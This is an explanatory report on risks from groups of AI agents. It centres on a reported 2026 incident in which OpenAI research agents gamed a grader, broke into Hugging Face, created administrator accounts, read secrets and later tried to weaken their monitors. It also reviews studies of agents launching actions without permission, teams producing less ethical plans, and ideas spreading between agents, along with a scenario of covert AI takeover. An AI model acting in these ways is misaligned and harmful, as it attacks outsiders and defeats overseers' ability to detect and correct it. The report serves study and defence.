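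Wolf also said that Hugging Face's security team noticed many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy, and soon realised that this was not an ordinary human attack. When the team tried to analyse it with closed AI models, the models' safety restrictions blocked the work, and the company had to switch to an open model that it could adapt and run itself. Wijk and colleagues ran into the same kind of restriction at OpenAI, which lifted it for them, but a company under attack may not get such an exemption in time.

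The agents also carried out smaller intrusions against other outsiders. They used a stranger's account on a file-hosting platform to store stolen data and took over a program that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal. Modal's own platform was not affected.

Agents also targeted OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left in the shared service and used it to regain administrator control. Agents then reached other parts of OpenAI's research systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI says this did not affect its customers' data. The episode shows that what agents leave in a shared workspace can lead later agents to repeat a failure, even after the original agents are gone.

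OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs after the alert of 19 July and blocked the test completely the next day. Responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the persistent model and models derived from it. It has since restricted network access for research agents and extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and testing. That monitoring had previously concentrated on agents that its staff used for coding.

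Even after these measures, OpenAI announced in late September that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, citing security problems. Financiarul reports that the company also suspended training of its most advanced systems.

In October, OpenAI disclosed two more incidents, in which agents had tried to weaken the systems that monitor them, according to t3n's *Sicherheitsvorfall bei OpenAI* (2026). In July, the agents had mostly tried to fool an automated grader, and their attempts to falsify records did not affect the logs that OpenAI's monitors read. Interfering with the monitors is more serious because OpenAI's plan for catching another attack early depends on them.

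## Whether safe agents make a safe group

Developers mostly test one agent at a time before they release a model. Those tests are a good guide to a group's safety only if safety is compositional, meaning that a group is safe whenever each member is safe alone. Anderson argues that safety often is not compositional. For example, a group can fail to accept correction from people even though each member accepts it alone, and it can be able to carry out a large attack that no member could carry out alone.

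A group of agents can be unsafe even if each member is safe. In 2017 many German petrol stations adopted programs that set prices using data on rivals, past prices and the weather. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study which found that this raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Each program did what its owner wanted, but together they seem to have learned to keep prices high. It is harder to establish how often groups of today's agents fail in this way, and how badly.

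### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues name seven factors that can lead agents to miscoordinate, fight or collude. In the table, the trading and textbook examples are theirs, and the charity, cartel and server examples come from the AI Village and from tests of Claude. The table's last two examples are hypothetical.

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | A trading agent manipulates a price benchmark and misleads other traders |
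| Network effects | A small change in one agent or connection alters the whole group | One agent's false claim about a charity ends up in several agents' emails |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours bad behaviour | Claude forms cartels after training to do business and resist hostile agents |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that react to one another create feedback loops | Two pricing programs push a biology textbook to $24 million |
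| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make promises that others believe | Agents lock one another out of a server because none trusts the others to stop |
| Emergent agency | Harmless parts combine into a new ability or goal | Agents that each answer a harmless question together produce dangerous instructions |
| Multi-agent security | Connections give attackers new openings | A hijacked agent passes malicious instructions to its co-workers |

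The factors overlap, and Hammond and colleagues don't claim the list is complete. It is useful for deciding what to test, but it doesn't show how likely each failure is. Later work has the same limit. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes how trading agents might destabilise an electricity grid, but the scenario is based on earlier research rather than observations of agents.

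### Agents that accept correction only when alone

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Researchers study this with the off-switch game, in which an agent can act at once, wait for a person's decision or switch itself off. If the agent is unsure whether its action would do good, it benefits from waiting, because the person will usually approve a good action and block a bad one. Suppose the agent expects the action to be worth μ, with a standard deviation of σ, and β measures how often the person chooses badly. The agent then waits if μ is between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β, a range that widens as the agent becomes less certain or the person more reliable.

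*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) adds a second agent. In a simple example from an early version of the paper, two countries' AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. Each system can respond at once or wait for its government. Each cell lists system A's payoff first, then system B's. A system that switches itself off gets a payoff of zero.

| | B acts | B waits | B is off |
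|---|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **A waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |

If B is off, A gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it waits. The same is true of B, so each system accepts correction when it is alone. But if A expects B to act, it gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting, so it acts too. Once both are acting, neither gains by being the only one to wait, so they get 3 each when they could have had 6.

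These two systems could still reach the better result if each trusted the other to wait. They also serve rival governments, so some conflict is unsurprising. The paper's final example removes both features. Two agents run advertising campaigns for one company under one manager, and both want the company to profit. Each is optimistic about its own campaign and pessimistic about the other's. An agent that waits risks the manager approving only the other campaign. The only stable outcome is for both agents to launch without permission, although each expects a better result if both wait.

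The failure also occurs further from the limit than in this example, where each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and would stop deferring even when alone at 0.5. Under Agrawal and colleagues' formula, launching without permission is a stable outcome whenever each agent expects its own campaign to earn more than 0.3 and the other campaign to lose as much.

If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, agents that accept correction when working alone also accept it in a group of any size. This condition would hold for agents working on unrelated jobs, but it fails when the actions interact, as they do when two campaigns share a budget.

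The result proves that a group can lose corrigibility, but it doesn't show how often real groups will, because language models don't calculate expected payoffs in the way the game assumes, and the game's agents choose simultaneously without communicating. It also assumes that an agent can override the person. If the software prevents this, the agents' reasons for wanting to do so matter much less.

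### Teams that behave worse than one agent

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct experimental evidence. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, gave the same 12 jobs to single agents and to teams running on the same model.

In ten of the jobs, a client asked a consultancy for a business plan. The requests were based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. One client wanted a regional bank to gain customers and profits. Countrywide Financial had pursued the same goal and paid hundreds of millions of dollars in a settlement over discriminatory lending. The team version of the consultancy had managers, specialists and interns that emailed one another. The other two jobs were to write programs. One program recommended news, and false stories attracted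 more views. The other decided which patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. A language model scored the ethics of the business plans against the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. People who did not know which plans came from teams rated 74 of the plans and found a similar difference, with teams averaging 0.38 and single agents 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal received a perfect ethics score, but refusals accounted for only about 22% of the gap.

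The records suggest two causes. First, the work was divided, so agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed to a plan without considering whom it might hurt, while a single agent had the whole plan in view. Second, objections did not stop the plans. When some consultants raised ethical concerns, their colleagues ignored the emails and later stopped writing to them. In the news job, an agent asked another to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation. The other agent approved it without comment, although it had written a more balanced program itself.

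Shen and colleagues also tried 90 versions of the consultancy with different sizes, roles and lines of communication. None of these changes made much difference, whereas changing the model had a much larger effect.

| Job | Ethics gap with Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business plans | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendation | 0.14 | 0.14 |

On business plans and sepsis, a team and a single agent scored almost the same with the newer model. On news, both improved equally, so the gap remained. Even there, a team of Opus 4.5 agents scored about 0.07 higher than one Opus 4.1 agent, so the model mattered more than whether agents worked alone or in a team.

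OpenAI's models did not show a consistent gap. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores both alone and in teams, and GPT-5 mini had trouble sending emails in the right format, so neither is a good test of whether a well-behaved model gets worse in a team. All the Claude models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But only testing the team revealed that the gap would close for sepsis and stay open for news, which a developer could not have predicted from the single-agent scores.

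### How ideas spread between agents

A bad idea that starts with one agent can also reach the rest of a group. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. The researchers gave one agent such an idea, allowed it only to send messages, and placed it among five others working on a coding project. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. A language model repeatedly rewrote the agent's instructions, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best. They counted another agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end.

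The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas spread more easily. One group of Haiku agents switched from its coding task to software for translating whale calls. Gemini agents that adopted AI supremacy often wrote programs to preserve the message, and they discussed "purging" agents that had not adopted it. They sent commands to the cloud system around them in only one of 20 trials.

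A second experiment tested whether an idea could spread through a large, loose network. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their conversation history, so the idea survived only if an agent had saved it in a file. If an idea passes to a new agent with probability p, it keeps spreading only when each agent carrying it meets more than 1/p others, or more than five when p is 20%. Some ideas lasted ten steps, but many changed on the way. A message about American dominance became a remark about depending on Linux computers. The most durable versions included an instruction to copy the text word for word.

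A short warning in the agents' instructions protected them almost completely, and Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the present risk real but limited. However, such a warning may not protect against every kind of spread. The ideas in these experiments did not help the agents with their assigned work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared working methods and news about the grader, which an agent with a task to finish has a reason to accept. A warning about strange ideologies might not have made it suspicious. Anderson also mentions research on influence through associations that neither agent notices, which would be much harder to filter.

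### Do rogue groups become more ambitious?

Anderson argues that groups of agents that escape control will tend to acquire larger goals, through three processes he calls formation, drift and selection. If he is right, a small incident could lead to something much worse.

Formation concerns which agents start groups. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing power and access than it has, so it is less likely to succeed alone and has more reason to recruit others. In July, agents looked for help after getting stuck, but their goals were small, and they were stuck because many of their tasks were impossible. The case therefore supports the idea that stuck agents recruit, but it provides no evidence that ambitious ones do. Anderson replies that as models improve, only the most ambitious goals will leave them stuck. That is plausible, but a faulty test can leave an agent of any ability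 stuck on a trivial goal.

Goals can drift within a group. If agents occasionally pick up new goals, the more ambitious ones should spread further, because they give an agent more reason to seek influence. Anderson calls this step more speculative, and it fits the evidence worst. After several days of messages, the July group's goal was still to pass its tests. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw goals drift in the opposite direction, towards weaker versions that new agents accepted more readily. Harmful ideas also spread less well than harmless ones. Neither case rules out slow drift over months, or drift among agents that gain something from a larger goal.

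If operators keep shutting groups down, selection should leave the groups that are most persistent and hardest to detect. OpenAI wiped the first message board without recognising its importance, and agents later built another. Anderson infers that the surviving groups will also be more ambitious, but persistence doesn't require ambition. The July agents were extremely persistent in pursuing a test score. Pressure to stay hidden might even favour groups with modest goals, because they use fewer resources and disturb fewer people. Anderson adds that accounts of the incident will enter future training data and could teach models to form groups, though he doesn't expect a large effect.

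The July group's narrow goal considerably weakens the argument as a prediction about current agents, but it doesn't make such groups safe. The agents' goal stayed small while their methods escalated from asking for help to breaking into a company, and those methods harmed Hugging Face. A group that is capable enough and regards nothing as off limits can do great harm while pursuing a trivial goal.

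### Routes to catastrophe

One of Anderson's worries is a sudden turn, in which many copies of a model begin to misbehave together. A bad idea might spread between them, or they might all encounter the same trigger, for example in a code repository that thousands of a company's agents use. None of them would need a hidden long-term plan. Some arguments for a model's safety rely on evidence that it has no such plan, but that evidence would not rule out a goal that appears only in a particular situation. He recommends monitoring the agents with models from a different family, which would be less likely to fail at the same time.

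The July attack is partial evidence for this. Nearly all the agents that had been active on the message board for several hours joined in. But as Anderson notes, agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The roughly 1,200 agents on the board were at most about 6% of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started on these tasks. Agents in the same situation behaved alike, but most copies were never in it. A trigger in a repository that every agent reads would reach all of them.

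In his September essay, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, Amodei warned that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines. He wrote that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, but gave no estimate of how likely this is. Security experts have questioned the claim because the internet is made up of many separate systems and a botnet run by AI would need enormous resources.

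To survive a shutdown, a group of agents would need a copy of the model and powerful hardware to run it on, which is a serious obstacle. The July agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could end their runs. Ordinary hijacked computers can spread malicious software, but few could run a leading AI model. Disrupting a few widely used providers would take far fewer resources and could still interrupt banking and air travel. People can also easily mistake ordinary failures for AI swarms. When outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and US aviation in November, the US homeland security secretary relayed a suggestion that superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK reports that the causes appear to have been a capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

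A third route is for people to misuse a group by splitting a harmful project among its members, none of which needs to be rogue. In 2025, a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Claude agents for espionage by dividing the campaign into tasks that looked harmless on their own. A monitor that examines each agent's record separately can miss such a project, and Anderson knows of no current monitoring scheme that examines the records together.

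### Cotra's assessment

Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack, thinks the most important danger is inside AI companies, where agents already have powerful hardware. She wrote in August that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She stressed that this was her personal view. She was alarmed by the number of agents, their willingness to sacrifice their own runs for the group, and their work on falsifying records.

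In Cotra's scenario, agents first set up a rogue deployment, meaning they keep running on the company's computers without its knowledge. They then weaken the systems that could detect them. Next, they recruit newer models and try to shape those models' goals. The company hands over more and more of its work to agents, until the group effectively controls the company. By then, governments and armies may depend on the same models. Cotra expected that leading agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, but she did not predict a takeover by that date.

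Cotra's "50%" is an impression of distance, not a probability. The scenario requires all five steps to succeed. If each had a 50% chance once the previous one had succeeded, the whole scenario would have about a 3% chance. At 80% each, it would have a 33% chance. Cotra's case for the higher numbers is that each success makes the next step easier, because a hidden group can use its access to protect itself. The case for the lower ones is that a company can stop the process at any step if it notices, and this group left an enormous amount of evidence. She replies that these agents were hardly trying to deceive people, and that later ones might try harder. OpenAI's October disclosure that agents had tried to weaken their monitors gives her reply some support.

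### Bad security, bad agents or a bad group?

A less alarming reading of the July attack is that faulty tests and poor security caused it, and that better engineering would have prevented most of the harm. This explains well how the agents got out, but less well why so many of them then chose to break into another company. Companies also make security mistakes regularly, so a model that is safe only when security is perfect is not very safe.

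The group seems to have made the attack both easier to carry out and easier to justify. Agents used methods that others had discovered, and some cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. There is also some support for the view that the group added little and that the attack was single-agent misbehaviour repeated 700 times. OpenAI's long-running model had already escaped a sandbox on its own to post a result on GitHub, and a single agent got the first secret files from Hugging Face's servers.

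Both objections weaken the case that July proved safe agents can make a dangerous group, because the agents weren't safe to begin with. Training had sometimes rewarded most of them for cheating, and many were probably looking for a way to cheat before they met any others. The experiments by Shen and colleagues are better evidence that safe agents can become dangerous together, because they compared one model's behaviour alone and in a team, though the harm was far smaller. Researchers could test how much the group contributed in July by giving the same agents the same impossible tasks on a sealed network with imitation outside companies, and letting only half of them exchange messages. If the isolated agents attacked just as often, the priority would be to fix the model. If they rarely attacked, a developer that tested only single agents would have missed most of the danger.

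## Rules and duties for those who deploy groups of agents

A company that deploys agents usually has no say in how their developer trained them, but it decides what they can change, which actions need a person's approval, and whether anyone tests them together. The Australian government's AI Safety Institute published a detailed guide to these decisions, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, in August 2026. For the guide, Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups. They found that companies rarely set out to connect agents from different parts of the business, but agents working for different people can still interact through a shared document, calendar or code repository.

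### One organisation or several

Reid and colleagues classify deployments by how much common control the agents are under. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept a common set of rules. In open environments, agents interact with strangers' agents, and no authority governs both.

An organisation that owns every agent can read all their instructions and records and stop any of them. Once a partner's agents join, it can't do this for every agent in the system. It also can't reverse a purchase or recall data without the partner's help. A company can end up in this position without noticing, for example when a customer starts using an agent to talk to the company's service agent. Even two departments of one business can count as separate organisations if each sets its own rules.

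Suppose a retailer's coding agents share a repository with the agents of a contractor building a delivery service. The contractor's agents label a change "approved" once another agent has reviewed it. The retailer's agents take the label to mean that a person approved the change, so they release it to the live shop, and the checkout stops working. Every agent followed its own organisation's rules, and testing either group alone could easily have missed the problem.

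Reid and colleagues name four governance practices that come under strain:

| Practice | What it involves | Problem in the shared repository |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Tracing an outcome to the agents and people responsible | Each company holds only part of the record |
| Authorisation | Ensuring that each agent acts on someone's authority | An agent mistakes another agent's label for a person's permission |
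| Oversight | Enabling people to understand what agents do and step in | The retailer's staff can't see how the contractor reviewed the change |
| Evaluation | Establishing that the whole system is fit for its purpose | Neither company has tested the two groups together |

They describe possible controls for each problem but leave the choice to the deployer, because a failure rate tolerable in meeting notes may be unacceptable in payments. One control they rate highly is to replace free text between agents with a form with fixed fields. In the example, the form would record who reviewed the change and whether the reviewer was a person. The two companies would also agree on what "approved" means, and the repository would reject incomplete forms. An agent can fill in a form in seconds, but people need longer to agree on the definitions.

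Fixed fields can still mislead. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated five kinds of office work with ten models from seven developers. In one of the five, agents passed along news of a discount that a finance manager personally favoured but the pricing committee had not approved. The final email misstated the status of the decision or the request in 38 of 150 runs. The error most often began in the status field of the customer database, which is the kind of field a form would contain.

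### Permissions for each agent and for the group

Narrow permissions give an agent access only to what its task requires. The contractor's agents could edit the delivery code, for instance, but not release anything to the live shop. An agent that delegates work should pass on only part of its own authority, and the software should check that authority again before each important action. Reid and colleagues illustrate the need for repeated checks with a buyer that lowers its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a long negotiation. The agent checks the limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

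Good experimental evidence supports this safeguard. In another simulation by Ma and colleagues, an agent asked a specialist agent for confidential information on behalf of someone who had permission to see only some of it. Restricted information reached that person in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist could have asked what the person had permission to see, but it never did. After the request was changed to include the person's permissions, no restricted information leaked in 20 new runs, and the agents still responded every time.

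An agent with narrow permissions has to wait whenever it needs a permission nobody foresaw, and it has less freedom to work around problems on its own. But narrow permissions can get a system into use sooner. Reid and colleagues report that many projects never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors won't approve agents whose possible actions nobody can list.

A group of agents can exceed an overall limit even when each agent has its own limit. Ma and colleagues had five customer-service agents, each with its own compensation limit, deal with the same customer. In 47 of 60 runs, their combined payments exceeded the company's cap. The agents could look up earlier payments, but did so less often when under more pressure to perform. For the shared repository, the equivalent safeguard would be a single limit on live changes for both companies' agents combined.

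### Reversible actions and human approval

The retailer could have released the contractor's change to a few customers first and kept the old version ready. Reid and colleagues also suggest restore points during long tasks and a cooling-off period before deals between organisations become final. These measures can slow work down. For example, a one-hour wait before every release also delays urgent fixes by an hour.

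The evidence that reversibility helps comes mostly from incidents, such as the rollback that recovered Lemkin's data after the Replit deletion. The discount experiment adds some indirect support. A handoff introduced wrong information in 96 cases, and in 60 of them later steps stopped the error before it reached the customer. This is a reason to leave the irreversible step, here sending the email, until last, although Ma and colleagues did not test a delay by itself.

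Reid and colleagues recommend considering human approval for actions that are irreversible, high-impact or unfamiliar, or that affect outsiders. Suppose the agents propose 200 changes a day and a careful review takes ten minutes. Reviewing every change would take more than 33 hours a day, while reviewing only the ten that affect payments or customer data would take an hour and 40 minutes.

Approval works only if the reviewer has time to think. Reid and colleagues warn that it can become a reflex, citing research on overtrust in automation and decision fatigue. The uncommented approvals that He and colleagues counted could be a sign of this. A deployer can cap each reviewer's workload and make agents wait when the queue exceeds the cap. It can also insert known faults into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, which is better evidence of careful review than the number of approvals.

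### A named owner and a test of the whole group

Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a named person who is responsible for how it is set up and what it does. If several agents share one account, it is impossible to tell which one made a change or to cut one off without stopping the rest. The responsible person also needs a way to stop subagents, which can otherwise keep running after their orchestrator stops. A time limit on each subagent would stop it automatically.

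Naming an owner hardly slows the agents down, though someone has to keep the register up to date. The case for naming owners rests on long practice in managing staff and computer accounts, not on experiments showing that owners prevent accidents. Having an owner is most useful when an outcome has no single decisive cause, because the company has already decided who must answer for it.

Testing the whole group takes more time. The retailer and the contractor would have to run their agents together in a sandbox, introduce faults such as lost or contradictory messages, and repeat the test because the same starting point can lead to different results. If the contractor refused, the retailer could build imitations of the contractor's agents, but these might behave differently. The results could also go out of date if either company changed its model or instructions.

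The evidence for group tests is nevertheless strong. Shen and colleagues had already found ethical failures in teams that tests of single agents would have missed. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, no model was safest in all five kinds of work, so a company can't skip group tests by buying a particular model. Ma and colleagues also had AI agents diagnose the failures and change the workflows, then ran each repaired workflow 20 times.

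| Failure | Original runs, ten models | After repair, one model setup |
|---|---|---|
| Payments exceed the shared cap | 47 of 60 | 0 of 20 |
| Report blames the vendor after a powerful executive does | 24 of 120 | 0 of 20 |
| Email misstates a discount's status | 38 of 150 | 3 of 20 |
| Restricted information leaks | 70 of 90 | 0 of 20 |
| Contract goes to a reviewer without the relevant policy | 149 of 240 | 0 of 20 |

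The two columns are not directly comparable, because the repaired versions ran with only one model setup. Zero failures in 20 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, since 0.86²⁰ is about 5%. New audits of the repaired workflows produced 30 further findings outside the original targets, two of which were unconfirmed leads. A company that repairs one failure should therefore test the whole workflow again.

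The contract experiment is also direct evidence of a trade-off with speed. Of the changes Ma and colleagues tried, removing time pressure gave the best combined improvement in sending contracts to the right reviewer and finding the decisive clause.

### Investigating an incident

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the attack on Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for independent investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to record such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

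In such an inquiry, investigators would establish which models took part, what safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning changed. They would ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training and judge whether the developer's planned remedy addresses it. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. They could learn more by removing parts of the training data and measuring how the model's behaviour changed.

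METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests using narrower inquiries to publish basic facts sooner. Wijk and colleagues' six days at OpenAI were closer to a narrow inquiry. Their work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process, according to an extract from their report republished by beSpacific (2026).

The retailer and the contractor can keep the records that investigators would need, although they can't examine how a model was trained. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. In the checkout failure, the retailer's standing instructions never defined "approved", which is a system factor. The contractor's ambiguous label is a contextual factor, and the agent's misreading of it is a cognitive error. Each cause suggests a different remedy, so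 investigators who stopped at the misreading would miss two of them.

Ezell and colleagues identify three kinds of information that an inquiry needs:

- Activity logs, including the user's requests and the agent's written reasoning.
- Documentation of the system and access to it.
- Information about the tools the agent used.

Public incident databases rarely contain such details because companies submit reports voluntarily and the material can be sensitive. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers and deployers to keep these details and give them to investigators on request.

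When two organisations are involved, investigators also have to combine their records. Reid and colleagues suggest that each organisation cryptographically sign the record of its own agents' actions and store it in a shared log that reveals any later alteration. A signature commits the organisation to its account but doesn't prove the account is true. They also suggest recording how the receiving agent interpreted each message. In the example, that record would show at once that the retailer's agent had misread the label.

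The retailer should be careful about giving the inquiry to its own agents. Ma and colleagues had agents investigate an incident that had an internal cause but that someone had already blamed on an outside vendor. The public reports wrongly blamed the vendor in 1.7% of cases when that person was an intern, and in 20% when the person was a vice-president with power over the investigating agent. The agent also opened fewer pieces of evidence in the vice-president's case. A smaller follow-up of 48 runs suggested that power mattered more than the title, but the difference could be due to chance. An independent check of the evidence before the report became official eliminated the false blame in 20 new runs.

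### What the law covers

The main AI laws and commitments deal mostly with the companies that build models, and they help little with a dispute like the retailer's. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose models but has no separate rules for groups of agents. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, require deployers to assign human oversight and keep logs, but they do not apply until December 2027 and would probably not cover a shop's checkout.

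The Act already requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues note that a draft of the accompanying code of practice called for a description of the chain of events and a root cause analysis. When they wrote in August 2025, the EU had not explained how to do such an analysis.

New York's RAISE Act applies to large developers of frontier models and takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it imposes no duties on the retailer in December 2026. Six technology companies promised internal controls and outside auditors in the White House accord of September 2026, but the accord is voluntary and does not bind the companies that deploy their agents.

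### Who pays when several parties' agents cause harm

An agent can't pay compensation. Reid and colleagues explain that current law depends on identifying a person or organisation that has obligations and that an injured party can seek a remedy from. They leave open how that law applies when many individually reasonable actions together cause harm and no participant made the decisive mistake.

At least three parties could be liable for the checkout failure: the retailer, the contractor and the developer of the model. Customers would probably turn to the retailer first, because they bought from it. The retailer might then try to recover its losses from the contractor, but it would have trouble showing a breach if the two had never agreed on what "approved" meant. The contractor could reply that the retailer's agent released the change.

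A contract can define in advance the terms that agents exchange, specify which records count as evidence, and divide the loss when nobody can identify a decisive cause. However, it can't remove the claims of people who didn't sign it. In an open environment, an injured party may have no one to claim against, because many agents have no identity that can be traced to an owner.
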